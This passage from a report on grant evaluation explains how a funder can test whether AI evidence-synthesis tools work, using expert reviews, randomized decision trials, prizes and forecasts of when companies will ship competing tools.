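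Experts who review the whole project can ask the team why it made its choices, which a blind comparison doesn't allow. They should have had no part in selecting the project, because people who recommended a grant will be tempted to interpret weak results kindly. The table's estimate covers four experts, each spending 20 hours on each of two reviews. Four is a reasonable number because, in one study that Wang cites, reviewers' average score predicted a funding board's decisions much better than any single reviewer's score, and using more than four reviewers helped little. But a board's decision is easier to predict than whether research will succeed.

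In a small field, the people who know most about a project are often the grantee's friends or competitors. It would help to know how much accuracy a funder loses by choosing experts whose own work is slightly further from the project. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is a registered trial that randomly assigns biomedical scientists proposals close to or far from their own work and compares their predictions with the projects' results.

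#### Testing decisions

Users may love a tool that makes their decisions worse. To test whether it does, a funder can randomly give some analysts the grantee's tool and others a general model, then ask both groups to make decisions for which the funder already knows the right answer. For example, the analysts could read the early evidence on two little-known job-training programmes and predict which one did better in a later, large trial.

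If the tool raises correct choices from 50% to 60%, detecting the improvement takes about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

decisions in each group, or 768 altogether. The table allows half an hour for each. One analyst can make several decisions, but these tend to resemble each other, so the funder would need somewhat more of them.

The analysts should also rate how helpful the tool was. If their ratings rise and their accuracy doesn't, the grantee has probably built something persuasive, and the funder should hesitate before paying to spread it.

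Real decisions in a ministry involve politics, deadlines and colleagues who haven't read the report, so success in the test doesn't guarantee better policy. For conceptual tools, the nearest equivalent to this test is the planted-mistake experiment described earlier.

#### Reviews a year later and prizes

A year after the grant ends, reviewers can ask whether anyone still uses the tool, which decisions it changed, and whether its conclusions have held up. The table budgets 100 hours for this. The funder should set aside money for the review at the start of the grant, because by the time the review is due, its staff will be busy with new grants and the grantee will have moved on. The review comes too late to help the original grant but can improve later ones, especially if the reviewers compare their verdicts with ratings from when the grant ended.

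Even a year may be too short to judge such a grant. The Good Science Project reports unpublished data showing slightly higher productivity and citations among scientists with more flexible NIH grants. It argues that any real benefit would be unusual discoveries over perhaps twenty years, which a short study of average citations would probably miss. A funder can't wait that long to decide on a renewal, but it can avoid treating one year without visible results as proof of failure.

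Prizes remove the need to predict who will succeed, because the funder pays only for finished work. They are also the strongest incentive in the table, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning they suit tasks whose important qualities are measurable. A prize for finding errors in published evidence reviews could work well if independent experts confirmed each error, but one for the "wisest" policy advice would mostly reward whatever impressed the judges. A funder could instead give prizes for old work that has proved useful, though researchers would need another source of income until then.

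A prize also costs more in total than the prize money, because teams spend their own money competing for it. If ten teams each spend $20,000 competing for $100,000, they spend $200,000 between them, and nine get nothing back. Companies can absorb that loss more easily than small nonprofits can, so a prize may attract the teams that least need charitable funding.

#### Predicting what companies will ship

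Even if all these checks show that a tool is excellent, a company may have been about to release the same thing. To test for this, the funder has to record before making the grant what it expects the tool to do, when it expects a company to offer something equally good, and how confident it is. These predictions should be specific enough to check, such as "By December 2028, experts will judge a public general model's reports at least as good as the grantee's in a blind comparison," rather than "AI companies will neglect evidence synthesis."

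Suppose the funder expects the grantee to finish in month 12 and companies to catch up in month 24. If the grantee finishes on time but a company releases an equally good tool in month 15, the lead is three months rather than twelve. The grant may have achieved about a quarter of what the funder expected, even though the grantee did everything it promised.

One such surprise could be bad luck, but a pattern across many grants is more informative. If the funder forecasts a 20% chance that companies will catch up with each of ten grantees within a year, it should expect this to happen about twice. If the forecasts were right and the cases independent, the chance of six or more would be below 1%. The cases wouldn't be fully independent, because one new model might overtake several grantees at once, but a funder that saw six or more should still lower its estimates of impact.

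Funding staff want their grants to matter, so other people should make the forecasts too. The table allows for five forecasters working four hours each, and AI forecasting systems could add estimates for a few dollars per question. The Social Science Prediction Platform already asks people to predict the results of studies, including Franzoni's trial, before anyone knows them, and bases rewards on accuracy.

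The comparison can mislead if a company copies the grantee's tool, because the lead will look short even though the grant caused the company to act. The funder can check whether the company had announced its plans before the grantee released anything. It can also track what happens to the projects it almost funded. If others built 12 of 20 such projects within two years, similar grants probably made less difference than their applicants claimed. Rejected projects may differ from funded ones, but companies can't have built them because of the funder's money.

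Excluding prizes, these checks would cost about $106,000, or just over a tenth of the $1 million grant. That is about twice the size of a $50,000 grant. For small grants, a funder could spend an hour recording its predictions, then choose a few projects at random for full testing after the work is finished. Grantees wouldn't know in advance which projects would be tested, and most would never have to prepare for a test.
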